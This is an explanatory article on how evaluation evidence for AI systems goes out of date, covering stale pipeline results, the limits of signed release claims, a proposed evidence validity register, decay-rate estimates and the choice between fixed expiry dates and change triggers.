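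One of the pipelines estimates home values in Cook County, Illinois, for property assessments. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line in the script that calculates how accurate and fair the valuations are. The script was missing from the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old figures. In August 2024 the maintainers added the scripts to the list. The replay found outdated results after 83 of the 264 changes before the August update and after none of the 141 that followed.

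Mukhopadhyay and Nalla do not claim that public projects represent industrial ones, and their program misses files when it cannot trace how the code opens them. The replay also assumes that developers let DVC decide what to repeat. They tried to confirm the effect directly by rerunning 40 flagged cases. Only three gave usable results, and the output changed in one of those three. Most of the others failed because files or software packages were missing or the code raised errors.

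### What a signature proves

Companies can sign a release claim so that others can check who made it and what it refers to. A program computes digests of the system's files and adds them to a statement, such as "release 12 answered 460 of 500 questions correctly". The person responsible signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the statement since. They can also recompute the digests to confirm that the statement refers to exactly these files.

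A valid signature can still accompany the wrong evidence. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built three automatic release checks and tried nine ways to get past them.

| Release check | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|
| All scheduled tests passed | 1 of 9 |
| Every required result has a valid signature | 3 of 9 |
| Signature, authorised signer, current policy, same use, same inputs and age limit | 8 of 9 |

The signature-only check rejected an edited result, a missing one and a release under an outdated policy. It accepted a result signed by the model's own developers, one from a different deployment and one that had expired. The strictest check caught all of these. No check caught a changed group definition in a fairness test, because that definition was not among the test's listed inputs. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran the strictest check on the real pipelines, it accepted outdated results after all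 1,237 changes for which the replay had found them.

Even if a signature covers every input, it shows only that the files haven't changed. When the kitchen shop shortened its return period but left the old policy page in place, every file the assistant used stayed the same. A signature from February would still be valid in March, even though the assistant was giving customers the wrong deadline. The digests also wouldn't change if customers started asking harder questions.

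The shop also rents its model, so it cannot compute a digest of the weights. It can sign its own prompt, policy pages and test results, but it can record only the provider's name for the model.

### R-BED's Evidence Validity Register

Voiding all evidence after any change is safe but wasteful. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, proposes that the consequence depend on the size of the change and on how much each piece of evidence relies on the changed part. For each piece of evidence, its Evidence Validity Register records the claim, the tests, the exact configuration and conditions, the person responsible, a review date and, optionally, a final expiry date. It also lists the parts the evidence depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. The default effects of a change are as follows.

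| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing permission until a deadline but cannot support new decisions. A claim that rests on invalid evidence becomes unresolved, and the person who authorised the system has to reconsider the authorisation.

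Suppose the kitchen shop's provider releases a major update to the model. The result for returns questions depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid. The shop's evidence on leaked addresses might remain valid after a review if the database returns only the customer's own orders, because that protection works whatever the model does. If the protection is an instruction in the prompt, the result depends on the model and the shop has to collect new evidence.

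If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. This prevents a team from keeping evidence valid by leaving the list empty, but an incomplete list is still a problem, as it was in the DVC pipelines.

Someone also has to judge the size of a change before knowing its effect. Anthropic's instruction to write less was one line in Claude Code's system prompt, and an engineer might well have classed it as a patch. If the coding evaluations had then listed the prompt as relevant but not critical, the register would not have required any action. Srivastava also points out that the register does not add up small changes, so the organisation has to set its own limit on how many it accepts between tests.

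R-BED is a proposal, and Srivastava states that nobody has tested whether the register or the rest of the method improves decisions. Srivastava illustrates it with an invented refund agent and calls the table's entries illustrative defaults.

### Estimating how fast evidence loses relevance

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, start from the decision that the evidence has to support. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence that evidence E justifies decision D, such as keeping a system in service. The decision is justified only if

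Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where τ is a threshold that the organisation sets beforehand, and sets higher for systems that can endanger people. They treat *temporal validity*, whether evidence is still current, as one of six properties that useful evidence needs. On this view the same old audit might still be good enough for a film recommender when it no longer is for a sepsis model. This too is a proposal. Srivastava and Sah leave the choice of confidence measure to each organisation and prescribe no thresholds.

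To turn the idea into an expiry date, an operator needs a *decay rate*, the speed at which evidence stops applying. In the simplest model, invalidating changes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year, and the probability that evidence of age t still applies is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

An operator who wants this probability to stay above 80% has to renew the evidence after 0.223/λ years.

Chauvin and colleagues' hourly tests of model endpoints give rough values of λ for one cause, changes behind the provider's address. They detected no change for OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of observation, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3/6.9 = 0.43 per year.

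| Endpoints | λ | Chance of no change in a year | Renew after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All providers | 0.86 | 42% | 95 days |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 11% | 37 days |
| OpenAI, upper limit | 0.43 | 65% | 188 days |

In the last row, nearly seven years without a detected change still supports an interval of only about six months, so a clean record does not justify relying on evidence indefinitely.

These values do not measure how fast the shop's claim becomes outdated, because many of the changes may have been harmless and the hourly tests could not detect new customer questions or return policies. Other causes make claims outdated at their own rates. For example, a provider that tested only writing, practical guidance and technical help would have lost about a quarter of its coverage in a year because of the shift in how people used ChatGPT, even if the model had stayed the same.

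Operators could get a better estimate by repeating the same full evaluation on many systems at regular intervals and recording when and why a verdict changed. They would have to include systems that nobody suspected of having problems, because testing only after complaints would make the rate of change look too high. Estimating the rate to within about 50% would require around 16 changed verdicts. If a verdict changes once every two years on average, that takes 32 years of observation, added up across systems, which no single operator can collect.

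A group of operators or a regulator could collect this data. New York's bias audits might have produced such a dataset, with yearly results for the same tools, if employers had not overwritten earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format for future laws of this kind.

Even a good average would be a poor guide to a particular system, because outdated results in the DVC pipelines were concentrated in under a third of the projects and rates of change differed widely between providers. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since updates cluster around new releases.

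### Fixed dates, triggers, or both

The main advantage of a fixed expiry date is that anyone can check it. A job applicant who reads that an employer's last audit was fourteen months ago knows that it has expired, without access to the model, the vendor or the applicant data. The company can also plan and budget for the next audit. Because the audit expires even if nobody has noticed a change, the next one can catch slow drift and forgotten dependencies.

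The drawback of a fixed expiry date is that it doesn't depend on whether the system has changed. Companies have to retest systems that have not changed, and a system that changes the day after its audit can run for almost a year on an audit of the earlier version. A shorter interval reduces the time a changed system can run without a new audit, but it makes companies retest unchanged systems more often.

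Triggers focus reassessment on actual changes, but they work only if the operator learns of a change and admits that it matters. A provider may not announce an update, as the hourly endpoint tests suggest. A company may also call a change minor because a new assessment would be expensive, and an outsider usually cannot contradict it. Some changes, such as a new law that makes old answers wrong, happen outside the system and do not appear in update logs.

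Under the combined rule, evidence expires on its date or at the first relevant change, whichever comes first. Srivastava states this rule for R-BED. The strictest release check in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's experiment works the same way, requiring both matching inputs and an age below the limit. European certificates also have a final date and a rule on substantial modification, but their terms of four or five years are long for software that may change every month.

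Suppose one change a year invalidates the kitchen shop's evidence, at an unpredictable time, and the shop's triggers catch 70% of such changes immediately. With a yearly test and no triggers, the shop would rely on invalid evidence for an average of six months after each change. With triggers alone, it might never discover the 30% of changes they miss. With both triggers and a yearly test, the average delay would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months, and testing every six months would halve that delay.

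A partial retest should renew only the evidence it covers. If the shop repeats only its returns questions after an update in June, its evidence on leaked addresses is still from January. R-BED gives each piece of evidence its own dates and ends an authorisation no later than the earliest final expiry date among the evidence it depends on. The shop's attestation would then show the age of its oldest necessary test, and a customer or regulator could see which part was due for retesting next.
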